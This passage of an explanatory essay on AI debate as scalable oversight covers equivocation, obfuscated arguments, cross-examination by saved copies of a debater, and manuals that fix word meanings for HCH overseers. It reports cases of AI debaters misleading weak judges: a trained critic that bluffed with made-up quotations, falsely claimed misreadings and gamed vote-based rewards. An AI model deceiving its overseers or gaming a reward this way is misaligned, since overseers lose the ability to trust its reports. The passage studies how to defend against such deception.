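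The judge sees only short summaries, each of which fits a huge number of different memory states. In the first round the honest debater can still locate the error, because the start and the claimed end are both definite. One halfway state follows from the start, another leads to the claimed end, and the two must differ in at least one bit. The honest debater asks the opponent for that bit and then knows which half to attack. After another round, the dispute concerns a stretch in the middle of the computation, and the descriptions of its start, midpoint and end are all vague. Many midpoints may fit the start and many others may fit the end, even if none fits both. The honest debater can't find the faulty half with any feasible number of questions. In this model, limiting the judge to short summaries is enough to create ambiguity, however well the debaters write.

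Ruling against anyone who makes an ambiguous claim would penalize honest debaters too. They can't avoid ambiguity either, since they have the same 250 characters and the same unfamiliar concepts to explain. Such a rule would also reward a debater for finding fault with the opponent's wording, as in the exchange about uneven ice.

The 2019 judges were told to assume that at least one debater was perfectly honest, and to rule against anyone they caught lying or misleading. Using a phrase in two senses would count as misleading, but a judge has to see both uses to catch it, and cross-examination is meant to reveal them.

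### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

An equivocating debater relies on shifting the meaning of a phrase. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reported that a dishonest debater could also win with claims that each had only one meaning, and called this the obfuscated argument problem. Both debaters know that the conclusion is wrong, but the argument is so large that neither can feasibly find the mistake.

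The paper's simplest example uses a very large number called RSA-2048. Someone who knows its factors can multiply them instantly, but no known method would find them in a reasonable time. The honest debater can prove that the number isn't prime, because quick tests can show this without revealing the factors. The dishonest debater claims that it has no factors smaller than some number and none larger, and chooses the dividing line so that either claim could easily be the false one. The honest debater knows that at least one of the claims is false but would have to factor RSA-2048 to say which. Asking the dishonest debater what "factor" means wouldn't help, even though the answer would be clear and correct.

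Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat debate in practice, because the honest debater could tell the judge that finding factors is much harder than testing for them. The physics puzzles worried them more. As far as they could tell, a dishonest debater could build an obfuscated argument for every puzzle they had studied, and a judge couldn't distinguish these from honest arguments, which can also be long and complicated.

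Barnes and Christiano describe how a dishonest debater can build an argument whose flaw is hard to find. The debater chooses a subclaim that would probably be true if the wrong answer were right, and has about a 50% chance of being true anyway. The debater argues that the subclaim is true and that it supports the answer, then defends each of these two claims in the same way. In a version they work out in formal logic, every claim splits into two, and exactly one claim at the bottom is false. After ten levels there are 1,024 claims at the bottom, so an honest debater who has to guess at every split has a 1 in 1,024 chance of reaching the false one.

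In the iceberg debate, the honest debater knew exactly what was wrong but had trouble showing it to the judge. Forcing the opponent to choose one meaning would have been enough. That tactic doesn't work against an obfuscated argument, because the dishonest debater can commit to every word of it and still win. Barnes and Christiano considered cross-examination a solution to ambiguity but had no solution to obfuscation, which Brown-Cohen and Irving later designed prover-estimator debate to address. Ambiguity and obfuscation can occur in the same debate. Barnes and Christiano also found obfuscation in free-text debates, but its benefit to dishonest debaters was less clear there because they already had easier methods, including ambiguity and deliberate misreading.

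### Judging which answer is better

Some claims are hard to judge even when nobody is being dishonest. Barnes and Christiano give the example of "The King of France is bald", when France has no king. People disagree about whether the sentence is false or neither true nor false, so a judge who rules on its truth must take a side in a dispute about language.

By 2020 the researchers had changed what the judge decides. The debaters now break a question into subquestions and answer them, and each may propose a different answer to one of the opponent's subquestions. The judge says which answer is better and need not say whether either is true. If Alice asks, "Why is recovery slower after physiotherapy?" and gives a reason, Bob can answer that it isn't slower. The judge can prefer his answer without deciding what kind of mistake the question contained. The 2019 rules were a partial step towards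 this, because the judge decided whether a claim was more accurate and helpful with an objection attached than without it.

Comparing answers should also help against vague ones, since the honest debater can offer a more precise one. It won't stop equivocation, because which answer is better still depends on what the question means. For example, the better answer to "Does the iceberg's displacement increase?" is "yes" if the question is about the ice below the waterline and "no" if it is about the water pushed aside.

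The researchers added another rule for arguments whose claims are all true but are misleading together. Each round now also includes the question of which answer is better, given everything the debaters have said in that round. The honest debater can continue the debate on this question and attack the step from X to Y by explaining why the claims don't support the conclusion. A dishonest debater who has used an ambiguous phrase can still respond by switching to X2, so this rule also needs a way to hold debaters to one meaning.

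All of this assumes that the original puzzle had a clear meaning, but some puzzles didn't. In 2019, the researchers tried to write dishonest arguments for several promising puzzles and found that a different answer was quite reasonable. They later appointed a "question-definer", who could tell debaters what a puzzle meant but didn't see the debate. They wanted to keep debates from turning into arguments about definitions, which they considered mostly a side effect of their experimental setup. Outside an experiment, though, the person asking the question may be just as unclear.

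### What later experiments looked for

Later debate experiments provide more numbers, but they mostly measure whether judges choose the correct answer and provide little information about how debaters use words. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* notes a 2023 finding that when judges questioned a single human adviser, many of their errors arose because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence. The original study, *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), argues that an opposing debater helps by pointing out "lies or misconstruals". Hiding evidence, however, differs from using a phrase in two senses. The study also warns that some questions may lead both sides to arguments too complex for the judge to follow, which would end in a stalemate.

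Two papers from 2025 deal with related problems. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* assumes in its simple form of debate that both debaters engage faithfully, and treats problems with their incentives as out of scope, which excludes strategic ambiguity. In *Debating for Better Reasoning*, models debate questions about an image that the judge can't see, and the paper warns that an eloquent model could lead the judge to a false conclusion by inventing a description. An invented detail is false however the judge reads it, so the problem there is the judge's lack of evidence, not ambiguity.

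One of the 2026 experiments had debaters split claims repeatedly, as the iceberg trick requires. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained small language models on prover-estimator debate, using questions about long passages of text. They found that the models settled into strategies that exploited weaknesses in the opposing model or conveyed no useful information. Their training measures included how well a model's probabilities matched the truth of each subclaim and how much reward the other model earned. A larger model labelled each subclaim true or false. A subclaim that was true on one reading and false on another would still get a single label, so the scores can't separate ambiguous subclaims from false ones.

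Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) planned for ambiguity in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They had two copies of a language model defend opposing statements about science and technology, in three turns of up to 100 words each. Each copy had to argue consistently with a broader position. For instance, a copy that defended a false statement about American policy on supersonic aircraft had to argue as though such aircraft had never existed.

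The researchers added this requirement to stop debaters from exploiting linguistic ambiguity, but they were concerned about a different danger from the one OpenAI had met. Their debaters were models trained to be truthful, and a truthful model that has to defend a false statement might end up agreeing with its opponent in different words. Human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it, with no such improvement when they heard only one adviser. The advisers had to meet the same requirement, so the comparison doesn't show how much it helped.

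*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), from Google DeepMind, provides the most direct recent evidence about wording. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), an AI judge's verdicts supply the reward. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues trained a model to solve competition-style mathematics problems and to criticise solutions, with a weaker model as the judge. The solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7% with a critic and 72.6% without one, and it held up better with the critic as training continued.

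The critic learned two main strategies. It pointed out steps that the solver had skipped or hadn't justified, which the judge often found convincing, and it complained about ambiguities in the problem, such as whether the numbers should be real or complex. The complaints about ambiguity rarely won a majority of the judge's votes. But the judge voted eight times on each solution and the critic's reward was its share of the votes, so a complaint that won two votes still earned a quarter of the full reward. This may be why the habit persisted through training. The critic complained about ambiguities even when its instructions told it to confirm correct solutions and raise only important flaws.

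Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting its visible response to fewer than 50 words. The critic relied mainly on bluffing. It made up quotations and falsely claimed that the solver had misread the problem, and the judge was easily swayed. Letting the solver reply improved the judge's verdicts, though the solver also began writing in capital letters and making accusations. False claims of misreading are especially dangerous if the judge takes the critic's word for them. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* reports similarly that debates about programming problems and visual puzzles helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge treated its criticism as a claim to check.

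These results show that trained debaters argue about wording and can falsely accuse each other of misreading. They don't show a debater winning by giving one phrase two meanings, and the setup made that unlikely because the judge ruled on the solver's final answer to a mathematics problem and the debate never narrowed to one step of the argument. Kenton and colleagues say their partly automated analysis of the debaters' tactics doesn't give a full picture, and they caution that results may differ on tasks where the correct answer is itself ambiguous.

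Kenton and colleagues also had trouble deciding how much to let a critic write. In early runs without a limit, the critic's responses grew much longer and it won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long answers. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, but the researchers say these limits also kept the critic from explaining subtle errors clearly. At 150 words, a critic has more than three times the space the OpenAI debaters had for their objections. That would make it easier to explain that "displacement" has changed meaning, but it also gives a dishonest critic more room to overwhelm a weak judge.

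## Cross-examination: making a debater commit to one meaning

Alice's claim that surgical patients recover in six weeks helps her only if she can choose what "recover" means after hearing Bob's objection. If Bob asks her what it means, she may already know which of her claims he plans to attack, and she can answer accordingly. In 2019, Barnes and colleagues added a rule that lets Bob ask an earlier copy of Alice, who doesn't know his plan. They call this cross-examination and credit the idea to a conversation with Chelsea Voss. It is like questioning two suspects in separate rooms, because what matters is whether the answers match.

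### The procedure

1. Alice writes a claim, and the organisers save a copy of her as she is at that moment. The copy knows everything that has happened in the debate so far and learns nothing that happens later.
2. Bob chooses something Alice has written, which may be a claim, an objection or an earlier answer under cross-examination, and asks the copy about it in at most 200 characters.
3. The copy answers in at most 200 characters. Bob can put the same question to a moderate number of copies, perhaps ten, which can't communicate with each other.
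4. Bob uses the answers to decide which part of Alice's argument to attack.
5. If it helps his case, Bob shows the judge his question and whichever answer suits him best. This takes the place of an argument he could have made, and the transcript names the debater who answered.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* describes cross-examination as erasing the opponent's memory of the debate and asking it to commit to whether a statement is true or false. The questioning happens outside the main debate, so the judge spends time only on the answers Bob decides to show.

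The copy has to choose a meaning without knowing which step Bob will attack. If it says "recover" means healed on a scan, Bob attacks the step from healing to going back to work. If it says "recover" means back at work, he attacks the six-week figure.

Alice's copies could also give different answers, but repeated questions make that risky for her. Suppose 70% of them would say "healed on a scan" and 30% would say "back at work". Ten copies would then produce both answers about 97% of the time, and Bob could show the judge the one that contradicts whatever Alice says later.

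Another benefit, according to Barnes and colleagues, is that debaters can question each other about many claims before the main argument starts, and the judge can treat as true any claim that both debaters accept.

### Counting primes up to 10

In the example that Barnes and colleagues give, a dishonest debater says there are nine primes up to 20, when there are eight. The dispute narrows to the false claim that there are five primes up to 10, which depends on the ambiguous word "between":

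1. There are three primes between 0 and 5.
2. There are two primes between 5 and 10.
3. Three and two make five, so there are five primes up to 10.

Before making any objection, the honest debater asks a copy what "between 5 and 10" means and requests an answer using the signs <, > and =. This stops the copy from explaining one vague word with another. If "between" has the same meaning in both ranges, there are four possible answers:

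| Which ends of the range count | Primes between 0 and 5 | Primes between 5 and 10 | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 2, 3, 5 | 5, 7 | Step 3: the total counts 5 twice |
| Only the upper end | 2, 3, 5 | 7 | Step 2: there is one prime, not two |
| Only the lower end | 2, 3 | 5, 7 | Step 1: there are two primes, not three |
| Neither | 2, 3 | 7 | All three: both counts are wrong and the total leaves out 5 |

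In the example, the copy answers that the range means more than 5 and at most 10. The honest debater therefore attacks step 2, and the last round is about whether that range contains two primes or one. The judge sees the copy's definition next to the claim and just has to notice that 7 is the only prime in the range. If the copy had included 5, the honest debater would have attacked step 3 instead.

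No single definition makes all three steps true, because then there would really be five primes up to 10. The same holds for any valid-looking argument for a false conclusion, however many meanings its words have. Once the meanings are fixed, at least one step must be false, although the honest debater still has to find it.

### The iceberg again

In the physics debates, a dishonest debater claimed that when air escapes from a floating iceberg, the ice sinks lower and its displacement increases, so the water spills over. Barnes and colleagues suggest asking a copy of the debater whether "the iceberg's displacement" means the ice and air below the waterline or only the ice, and they work through three outcomes.

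If most of the copies say "displacement" means only the ice's displacement, the claim that displacement increases is true, because more of the ice is now under water. The honest debater accepts the claim but disputes the conclusion. Water spills over only if the total displacement increases, and having more ice under water doesn't show that it does.

Most of the copies say it means the ice and the air. With that meaning, the conclusion would follow if the displacement increased, so the honest debater attacks the claim that it does. The air escapes instead of sinking lower with the ice, so the space it took up under water no longer counts toward the displacement.

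If the copies refuse to answer, or say that neither description is right, the honest debater rewrites the question to address their complaint and asks again. If they still won't answer, the honest debater shows the judge a refusal as evidence that the opponent is being evasive. Barnes and colleagues say only that they hope this would work.

Cross-examination lets the honest debater quote the opponent's own definition of "displacement" and then make an ordinary objection to one step of the argument. Without it, the debater had to explain to the judge that the word had changed its meaning between two rounds. The judge still has to understand the difference between the ice alone and the ice with its air, but no longer has to work out what the opponent meant earlier.

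One question settles this case only if the phrase has two readings, and "the displacement due to the iceberg" had more than a dozen. Barnes and colleagues give what they call a "hand-wavy" argument that cross-examination would also work for phrases with that many readings. A debater has to work out every detail of an argument at the start, because it may have to answer any question about the argument through copies of itself that can't confer. If the details are consistent, the honest debater can look for the false one, and if they aren't, some set of questions should reveal the inconsistency.

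### A computation too large to describe

The argument is more exact for a computation of 2ⁿ steps whose memory is too large for the judge to read. Suppose the computation has about a billion steps (n = 30), the memory holds a million bits, and the judge can read at most 10,000 bits in the whole debate. Alice claims a false final result, and Bob has to show the judge one step that went wrong.

In the first round, Bob needs only one question, because the halfway state that follows from the start differs in at least one bit from the halfway state that leads to Alice's claimed end. (Only one halfway state leads to that end if every step can be undone.) Suppose bit 5,017 is 1 in the first state and 0 in the second. Bob asks Alice for her value of that bit. If she says 1, her halfway state can't lead to her claimed end, so the second half contains an error. If she says 0, her halfway state can't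 have come from the start, so the first half contains an error. (Barnes and colleagues swap the two halves, apparently by mistake.) Bob doesn't need a copy, because either answer tells him which half to examine.

Now suppose Bob attacks the second half, which starts from the halfway state. Alice has fixed only one of that state's million bits, so Bob can't run the computation forwards from it. When she describes a new midpoint, he no longer has two definite states to compare. Asking for more bits hardly helps, because even if Alice's answers used the judge's whole allowance, 990,000 bits would still be unspecified. After another round, both ends of the disputed stretch may be only partly specified, and Alice can keep filling in details to suit whichever half Bob attacks.

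Cross-examination removes this freedom by sending the questions to copies of the debater saved at the start of the debate. Bob might ask for bit 5,017 of the memory after step 400 million. The copies don't know which part of the computation is in dispute, so their answers can't depend on it. For every bit at every step, they give one value more often than the other, unless they give both with equal probability. If the probabilities are equal, ten copies will contradict each other 99.8% of the time, and Bob can show the judge the contradiction.

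Together, the more common answers make up a complete list of a billion memory states, though nobody writes it down. The list starts with the real input and ends with a false result, so at least one state doesn't follow from the one before it. Bob knows what the copies would answer, so he can find such a state by binary search. If a stretch of the list contains an error, so does at least one of its halves. After about thirty rounds, the dispute is over a single step, which involves few enough bits for the judge to read.

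Alice can either give the judge the bits on the list, which shows that the step is wrong, or change at least one bit to make the step look right. If she changes a bit, Bob asks ten of the starting copies for it. If 60% of the starting copies give the value on the list, the chance that none of the ten does is about 1 in 10,000, so Bob almost certainly gets an answer that contradicts hers.

### From PSPACE to NEXP

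Without cross-examination, a computer can work out who should win a debate by trying every possible exchange in turn. It needs only enough memory for one transcript at a time, so this form of debate can't solve problems outside PSPACE.

Cross-examination breaks this method because a copy hasn't seen the later part of the game, so it must give the same answer whatever happened there. The computer can't choose a convenient answer for each possible continuation. It has to find one table of answers that works for all of them, and the table may be exponentially long. Barnes and colleagues say this raises the power of debate to NEXP, the class of problems in which a "yes" answer has a proof that may be exponentially long and take exponential time to check. Nobody has to write out the proof, because the judge can look up any line by asking a copy, and the opponent points to the line with the mistake.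 NEXP contains PSPACE, and most researchers believe it is larger, though nobody has proved it.

*Competition Adds Complexity* (Goldsmith and Mundhenk, 2007) gives related results for games played by teams whose members each see only part of what is going on. Deciding whether a cooperating team has a strategy with a positive expected reward is among the hardest problems in NEXP. With a competing team, the problem moves up to NEXP with an oracle, a device that instantly answers questions in NP. A debater and its copies resemble a team of this kind, since they win or lose together but haven't seen the same things.

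The NEXP result assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2024) point out in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* that this allows protocols in which an honest debater could win only by searching through every possible solution, which no real model could do. They look for protocols in which the honest debater does little more work than it takes to solve the problem, even against a dishonest debater with unlimited power.

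*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* includes a protocol with a broader form of cross-examination, in which the judge as well as the debaters can question independent copies of both sides. One debater writes out a whole computation, the other names a step it says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. The paper proves that for a computation of T steps, the debaters' work grows roughly in proportion to T log T and the judge's only with log T, while the number of human judgements stays constant. Its motivating example is a model that drafts contracts, where a person would check a small fixed number of sentences however long the contract was. The protocol covers problems that a computer could solve in a reasonable time with access to human judgements, which is a far smaller class than NEXP but closer to what a model could do.

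This theorem treats human judgement as a fixed function that gives each question one answer. Other theorems in the paper let the answers vary at random, as they do when different people read the same sentence. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) studies such a protocol, in which a prover claims that a computation usually gives a certain result and a cross-examiner disputes it. If the debate ends without anyone stopping it to have a claim judged, the prover wins. Random variation is easier to handle than ambiguity. Averaging over many people reduces random variation, but it wouldn't stop a debater from using one reading for one step and another for the next.

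*Debate is efficient with your time* uses "cross-examination" differently, for a protocol without copies. Alice writes down the output of every gate in a circuit, Bob points to one gate, and the judge compares its output with its two inputs. For a circuit with a million gates, the judge reads about 23 bits, 20 to find out which gate Bob means and three to check it. Alice is committed because she has written everything down. Questioning saved copies commits her in the same way when the full record would be too long to write.

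### Meaning as what a snapshot would say

Bob can also misrepresent Alice, for example by attacking a meaning of "recover" that she never had in mind, so the debate needs a way to settle what she meant. A participant in the discussion of the OpenAI work, apparently one of the researchers, said they defined the intended reading of a question as the one that a snapshot of its writer, taken at the moment of writing, would give. What the writer says later doesn't count. The same test works for claims like Alice's.

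The difficult cases came from a suggestion by Scott Garrabrant, an AI researcher. He was considering debates about yes-or-no questions, and he proposed a way to put any question in that form. For example, someone could ask a debater whether to eat the dish the debater would recommend for dinner. A snapshot of the question's writer couldn't say whether this was equivalent to "Should I eat potatoes tonight?", because the writer doesn't know what the debater thinks. But the snapshot could say whether the two questions would be equivalent if the debater thought the writer should eat potatoes. The reply was that this should work as long as the question referred to only one debater's beliefs.

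The researcher felt "fairly ok" about defining debaters' questions this way and less sure about the question that starts the debate. On this view, a person who consults an AI system is asking only what to do, and the meaning of that question depends on how the person would clarify it. It wasn't clear whether the meaning should include things the person doesn't yet know. When the patient asks which treatment is better for her, she may never have heard that one of them often leads to a second operation. A snapshot taken at that moment contains no view on how much this matters. If she thinks about it for a day and decides that it matters a lot, she may be explaining what she meant all along or changing her mind.

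Another participant pointed out that some questions, such as whether viruses are alive, have no definite answer that clarification would reveal. People dealt with that question by learning about the borderline features of viruses and no longer insisting on a yes or no. A debate could do something similar by allowing a tie. But a tie doesn't help someone who has to choose between two actions, like the doctor's patient choosing a treatment.

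### Versions for people

Nobody can save a copy of a person, so Barnes and colleagues designed two games with similar incentives.

In good-faith backtracking, the debate returns to an earlier round whenever a debater gives an answer that the opponent didn't expect. If Alice's explanation of a phrase surprises Bob, they go back to the round in which she used it, she confirms what it means, and they replay the debate from there so Bob can choose a different attack. When they reach the end without going back, each has correctly predicted every answer that mattered, which is as good as having had the other's commitment from the start. A losing debater could make the game exponentially long by repeatedly asking to go back, so the method depends on both debaters acting in good faith.

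The other game uses teams of two and needs less trust:

1. Alice's and Bob's partners leave the room. Alice and Bob debate, and each can write unlimited notes on what their words mean, which both of them can read but the judge can't.
2. In round 5, Bob asks Alice what she meant by a phrase in round 2. He suspects that her answer has been shaped by the rounds in between, and he challenges it.
3. Alice's partner returns, reads the debate and notes only as far as round 2, and answers the same question.
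4. Bob's partner reads the whole debate so far and both answers, and guesses which answer came from Alice's partner. If the guess is right, Bob's team wins.

If Alice had one meaning in mind and recorded it in her notes, the two answers should look much the same, so Bob's partner can only guess. If she has changed her meaning, her partner's answer should stand out.

Barnes and colleagues hadn't tested the team game and expected it to need some work. Readers soon found problems. A blind guess is right half the time, so a team that expects to lose should always challenge, even if a wrong guess means losing the game. One reader called this a fatal flaw and said an unjustified challenge should have almost no chance of success.

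The game also leaks information. Bob's partner reads the whole debate, while Alice's partner reads only part of it. If matching answers simply cancel the challenge, a team could challenge just to let its second player catch up. If each debate allows only one challenge, a dishonest team could use it early so that the honest team can't. Another reader noticed that Alice's partner might guess how the debate went and give the answer that now suits Alice.

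The reader who objected to the blind guess suggested replacing it with a yes-or-no question. Alice and her partner would both answer, and Bob would win if they disagreed. But Bob could then ask something so obscure that two honest people might well disagree, like whether a falling tree makes a sound if nobody hears it. Another participant worried that Alice and her partner could agree to say "yes" to everything. The reply was that Bob could word his question so that "yes" helped his case. The same participant defended the original game because its human guesser can treat "dog" and "canine" as the same answer when the difference doesn't matter, which a mechanical comparison of the answers can't do.

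### Evasion and honest mistakes

Copies of AI systems avoid the problems with partners and notes, but several others remain. Barnes and colleagues worried most about evasion. A copy asked whether some claim C is true might reply that the question is badly framed and that C is neither true nor false. They answer that Alice then can't rely on C later, because Bob would show the judge that reply. She has to say something definite to make an argument, and Bob can focus his questions on that. They still thought some mixture of evasion and inconsistency might defeat cross-examination, and that it might give a dishonest debater new ways to delay a debate or force a draw.

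Badly worded questions are a problem for AI systems too, because an honest debater's copies won't always give the same answer, and the opponent can show the judge the worst one. If an honest copy gives a misleading answer 5% of the time, a dishonest debater who asks ten copies has about a 40% chance of getting at least one. The judge would then need to distinguish a slip from a lie, or see how many copies gave each answer. The rules let the questioner show one answer out of ten, which helps catch liars but also makes honest mistakes look worse.

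Honest arguments can also use one symbol for two things. A reader gave the example of an x that stands for 2 at first and 4 after someone squares it. The reader thought the surrounding text would usually make the meaning clear. That seems right for a short calculation, but in recursive debate the judge may see only a small part of the argument.

The judge also has to recognise a contradiction. In a later online discussion, a critic of debate imagined an inventor who shows your boss a box that supposedly produces endless electricity. You say such machines are impossible, but your boss doesn't know the physics and can see that the box produces a little power. Shah replied that you could cross-examine the inventor and show that, in other contexts, the inventor would agree that such machines are impossible.

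The critic objected that both debaters are the same AI system, so both would admit this. Shah answered that only the dishonest side would have to change its answer, so penalising inconsistency would favour honesty. The critic replied that the penalty gives training a second goal that is hard to define, since nobody has said how much each inconsistency should count, or what to do when several subclaims depend on one. This matters less in recursive debate, because the verdict depends on a single step and an inconsistency counts if it affects that step. The critic also asked what happens if nobody can explain "energy" to the boss, since a judge who doesn't understand two answers can't tell whether they conflict. Shah didn't expect the gap between judges and debaters to be so large that no amount of explanation would help.

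### What training might produce

The proof also assumes that Bob can predict what Alice's copies will say. Barnes and colleagues justify this by making the debaters copies of the same model, so that each knows what the other knows. A reader objected that two copies can have the same information and still work out different things from it. If two copies of a person raced to solve different puzzles, each would concentrate on their own and learn little about the other's. Someone replied that the debaters could share their internal calculations as well as their trained weights, for example by having one network speak for both sides. They were fairly uncertain about this but thought that whether anything like debate would work was a bigger uncertainty. *How to Avoid Debate* also challenges the assumption, saying it may be unrealistic to expect two equally able models, one of them truthful, and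 proposes proofs that need only one model.

Even with shared knowledge, training may not stabilize. Barnes and colleagues explain this with two teams of two playing rock-paper-scissors. All four players are copies of each other, and teammates must make the same move or lose, but they can't agree on one in secret. Teammates who choose at random match only a third of the time, and if they follow a rule instead, their opponents know it and can beat it. A dishonest debater has a similar problem, because its copies must agree with each other without being predictable to the honest debater, which is another copy. The researchers thought this game had no equilibrium, meaning no set of strategies that neither side would want to change, and expected that this could make training strange or unstable.

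An equilibrium might not be enough either. Guan and Hou studied prover-estimator debate, a different protocol designed with equilibrium incentives in mind, and concluded that models trained by gradual adjustment didn't reliably learn to act on those incentives.

Early in training, both debaters will probably be dishonest some of the time. The judge is told that one side is perfectly honest, so the reward may distinguish complete honesty from any dishonesty without favouring the less dishonest of two liars. A reader suggested that the reward would still favour the less dishonest debater, because the worse liar is likely to be caught first. Cross-examination should strengthen that effect by making lies easier to catch. The reader added that much depends on how judges treat inconsistencies about irrelevant points, since a debater who is caught will quickly argue that the point doesn't matter.

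### Tests with people and models

Barnes and colleagues say that cross-examination seemed promising in several practical examples. They don't report how often judges chose correctly with and without it, and their human debaters could only approximate the copies. Their argument for cross-examination is clear, but their evidence is their own impression, formed while they were still revising the rules.

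*Cognitive Science*, part of the UK AI Security Institute's research agenda, calls for research on whether human experiments can replicate the benefit of cross-examination. It notes that more recent human debates, such as those in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, left cross-examination out. It also warns that such a study needs careful design, because no experiment can fully reproduce a snapshot of a person's state of mind. The agenda also calls for human experiments on whether small changes to the input of an oversight protocol lead to very different results. Those experiments would be useful here too, since cross-examination depends on copies giving the same answer to slightly different questions.

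Language models make the copying easy. Someone can give a model the debate up to the moment it made a claim, leave out the rest, and ask it what the claim meant as many times as they like. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* calls cross-examination "quite natural" for language-model debaters. Even so, no published experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested it in this form. Several come close in name or design:

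- In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), human judges could question either of two GPT-4o debaters or ask for clarification during three rounds. The debaters answered with the debate so far in front of them, so they could fit their answers to it.
- *Do LLM Debates Repeat Arguments Differently Across Languages?* (2026) includes "cross-examination" turns of exactly five sentences in debates between models from four companies. These are ordinary turns in an eight-turn debate, and the study measures how much the models repeat earlier arguments.
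- Carro and colleagues had both debaters write at the same time, each seeing only the earlier rounds. This stops a debater from adjusting its wording to the opponent's argument within a round, but it can still do so in the next one.

A direct test would use questions that contain a phrase with two useful readings, and compare judges who see answers from saved copies of the debater with judges who see answers from the live debater. Without the second group, we couldn't tell whether an improvement came from using copies or just from asking for a definition. The method could also be tried in mathematics, where the critic that Kenton and colleagues trained against a weakened judge learned to claim falsely that the solver had misread the problem. The judge could ask a copy of the solver, saved after it finished its solution but before it saw the criticism, how it had read the problem.

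## Manuals, definitions and worked examples for overseers

Cross-examination is used to find out what a debater meant by something already written. A manual is meant to settle meanings beforehand, by explaining to every overseer how to read the words that questions are likely to contain. William Saunders suggested such a manual for HCH, the idealised tree of people who pass each other subquestions, in a post about three ways of picturing those people.

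### Three pictures of the human in HCH

In Saunders's first picture, the human is Bob, the untrained crowd worker described earlier. The case for trusting a tree of Bobs is that each one means well, thinks in human concepts, and writes to the others in ordinary language, which someone could monitor. The tree should then reason much as people do, and be less likely to misinterpret human values in some unexpected way.

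The second picture replaces the human with a lookup table. A safety team led by Alice writes down 100 million possible questions, which the team claims capture all human reasoning, along with the subquestions to ask for each one and simple computer code that combines the subanswers. When a question arrives, the computer looks it up in the table, so nobody has to think about it. People would trust this system because of what Alice's team knows about safety, what it can prove about the table and how the table performs in demonstrations. The picture is more a way of thinking about HCH than a practical plan. At ten minutes per entry, 100 people would need most of a century to write the table.

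The third picture uses Bob again, but now Alice's team has trained him. The team writes a manual on how to split and answer questions, Bob studies it and applies its rules, and the team monitors his work. The team has also run many experiments with people like Bob, so it knows roughly what he will do with a given question. Saunders describes Bob as a compressed lookup table, needed only because the full table is too large to write. Saunders compares this to translation, where nobody could list the German for every possible ten-word English sentence, but people can learn to translate any of them.

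Saunders considers the first picture incomplete. Good intentions and human concepts might make a tree safer than a computation without people. But he would find it hard to trust a growing tree not to hand over control, on purpose or by accident, to an unsafe process. He thinks careful design by Alice's team could prevent this, but leaves open how much of the design work has to deal with safety.

The manual and the lookup table also differ in how they handle the meanings of words. When a commenter worried that small differences in understanding would accumulate, Saunders answered that the manual could contain definitions and examples of how to interpret questions, and that the people writing a lookup table could coordinate among themselves. The same team writes each question in the table and the entry that answers it, so they can agree that "recovery" always means going back to work, and no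 one reinterprets it later. But the computer matches only the words. If one writer uses "How long is recovery?" to ask about work and another uses it to ask about scans, both get the same answer, so the team has to give the two meanings different names. With a manual, Bob has to recognise which meaning a question calls for.

### What a manual can settle

A definition specifies which cases a word covers. Alice's team could define a recovered patient as one who can do every task her job required before the injury, and Bob would then know that a good scan isn't enough. Definitions should also help a low-bandwidth overseer, who may see only inputs from a small finite set. The manual is the same for every question, so it doesn't add to the number of possible inputs, and developers only have to check it once. If it defines "work recovery", those two words can replace most of a 20-word question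 about a patient who delivers post on foot. But the words in a definition are also unclear in some cases. Bob may still wonder whether a patient who gets through her round on strong painkillers "can do" her job.

A guideline tells Bob what to assume by default and what to do when a question is unclear. For example, it might tell him to assume that questions are about adults, and to give an answer for each reading when he can't choose between two. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) gives similar advice to researchers who use models to label texts. It recommends clarifying definitions, adding examples near the boundaries of categories, and stating explicitly how to handle ambiguous cases. But Bob has to notice that a question is unclear before he can follow such a guideline, and he won't notice if he has only ever thought of recovery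 as healing.

Worked examples can show a standard that is hard to put into words, such as how much detail is enough or how cautiously to report a small trial. Bob can compare his draft with a good answer and a poor one, but he still has to judge which features of those answers matter.

The following entry is an invented illustration, including its figures:

> *Recovery time*
>
> Definition: the time from the start of treatment until the patient can do every task her job required before the injury.
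>
> Guideline: if a source measures something else, such as healing on a scan, give its figure and state what it measured. If the question doesn't mention a job, assume one that involves standing and walking.
>
> Example question: "How long is recovery after knee surgery for a roofer?"
>
> Good answer: "About 14 weeks in one trial of manual workers. Most could do desk work after 5 weeks."
>
> Poor answer: "Six weeks." (The trial counted patients as recovered when a scan showed healing.)

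With this entry, Bob wouldn't give the doctor a figure about scans when she wanted one about work. But suppose she asks, "How long is recovery after physiotherapy for someone who delivers post on foot?" In the only good trial, the typical patient went back to full rounds in week 8, stopped in week 11 because the pain returned, and went back for good in week 20. Both week 8 and week 20 fit the definition, since the patient could do every task in both. Neither the guideline nor the example about the roofer covers relapses. If relapses are common after physiotherapy and rare after surgery, Bob's choice of week could decide which treatment looks faster.

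Alice's team could add "without a relapse" to the definition, but they would have to say how long the patient must go without one. A broader guideline might help more, such as telling Bob to mention anything that would change the answer. He would then report both dates, if he realised that they mattered and had room to explain.

A manual also changes which errors overseers make. In the earlier example, each of the tree's 120 subquestions had a 1% chance of being misread. If a manual cut that to 0.1%, the probability that overseers read all 120 as intended would rise from 0.30 to 0.89. But this calculation assumes that errors are independent, and they would not be if a bad definition misled every overseer who used it.

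A manual could also help judges in debates. If a manual had defined "displacement" as the volume of water pushed aside, the dishonest debater in the iceberg debate couldn't have switched to talking about the ice. But its writers would have had to know in advance that the word was ambiguous, and a dishonest debater can look for terms they left undefined.

### Wei Dai's objection

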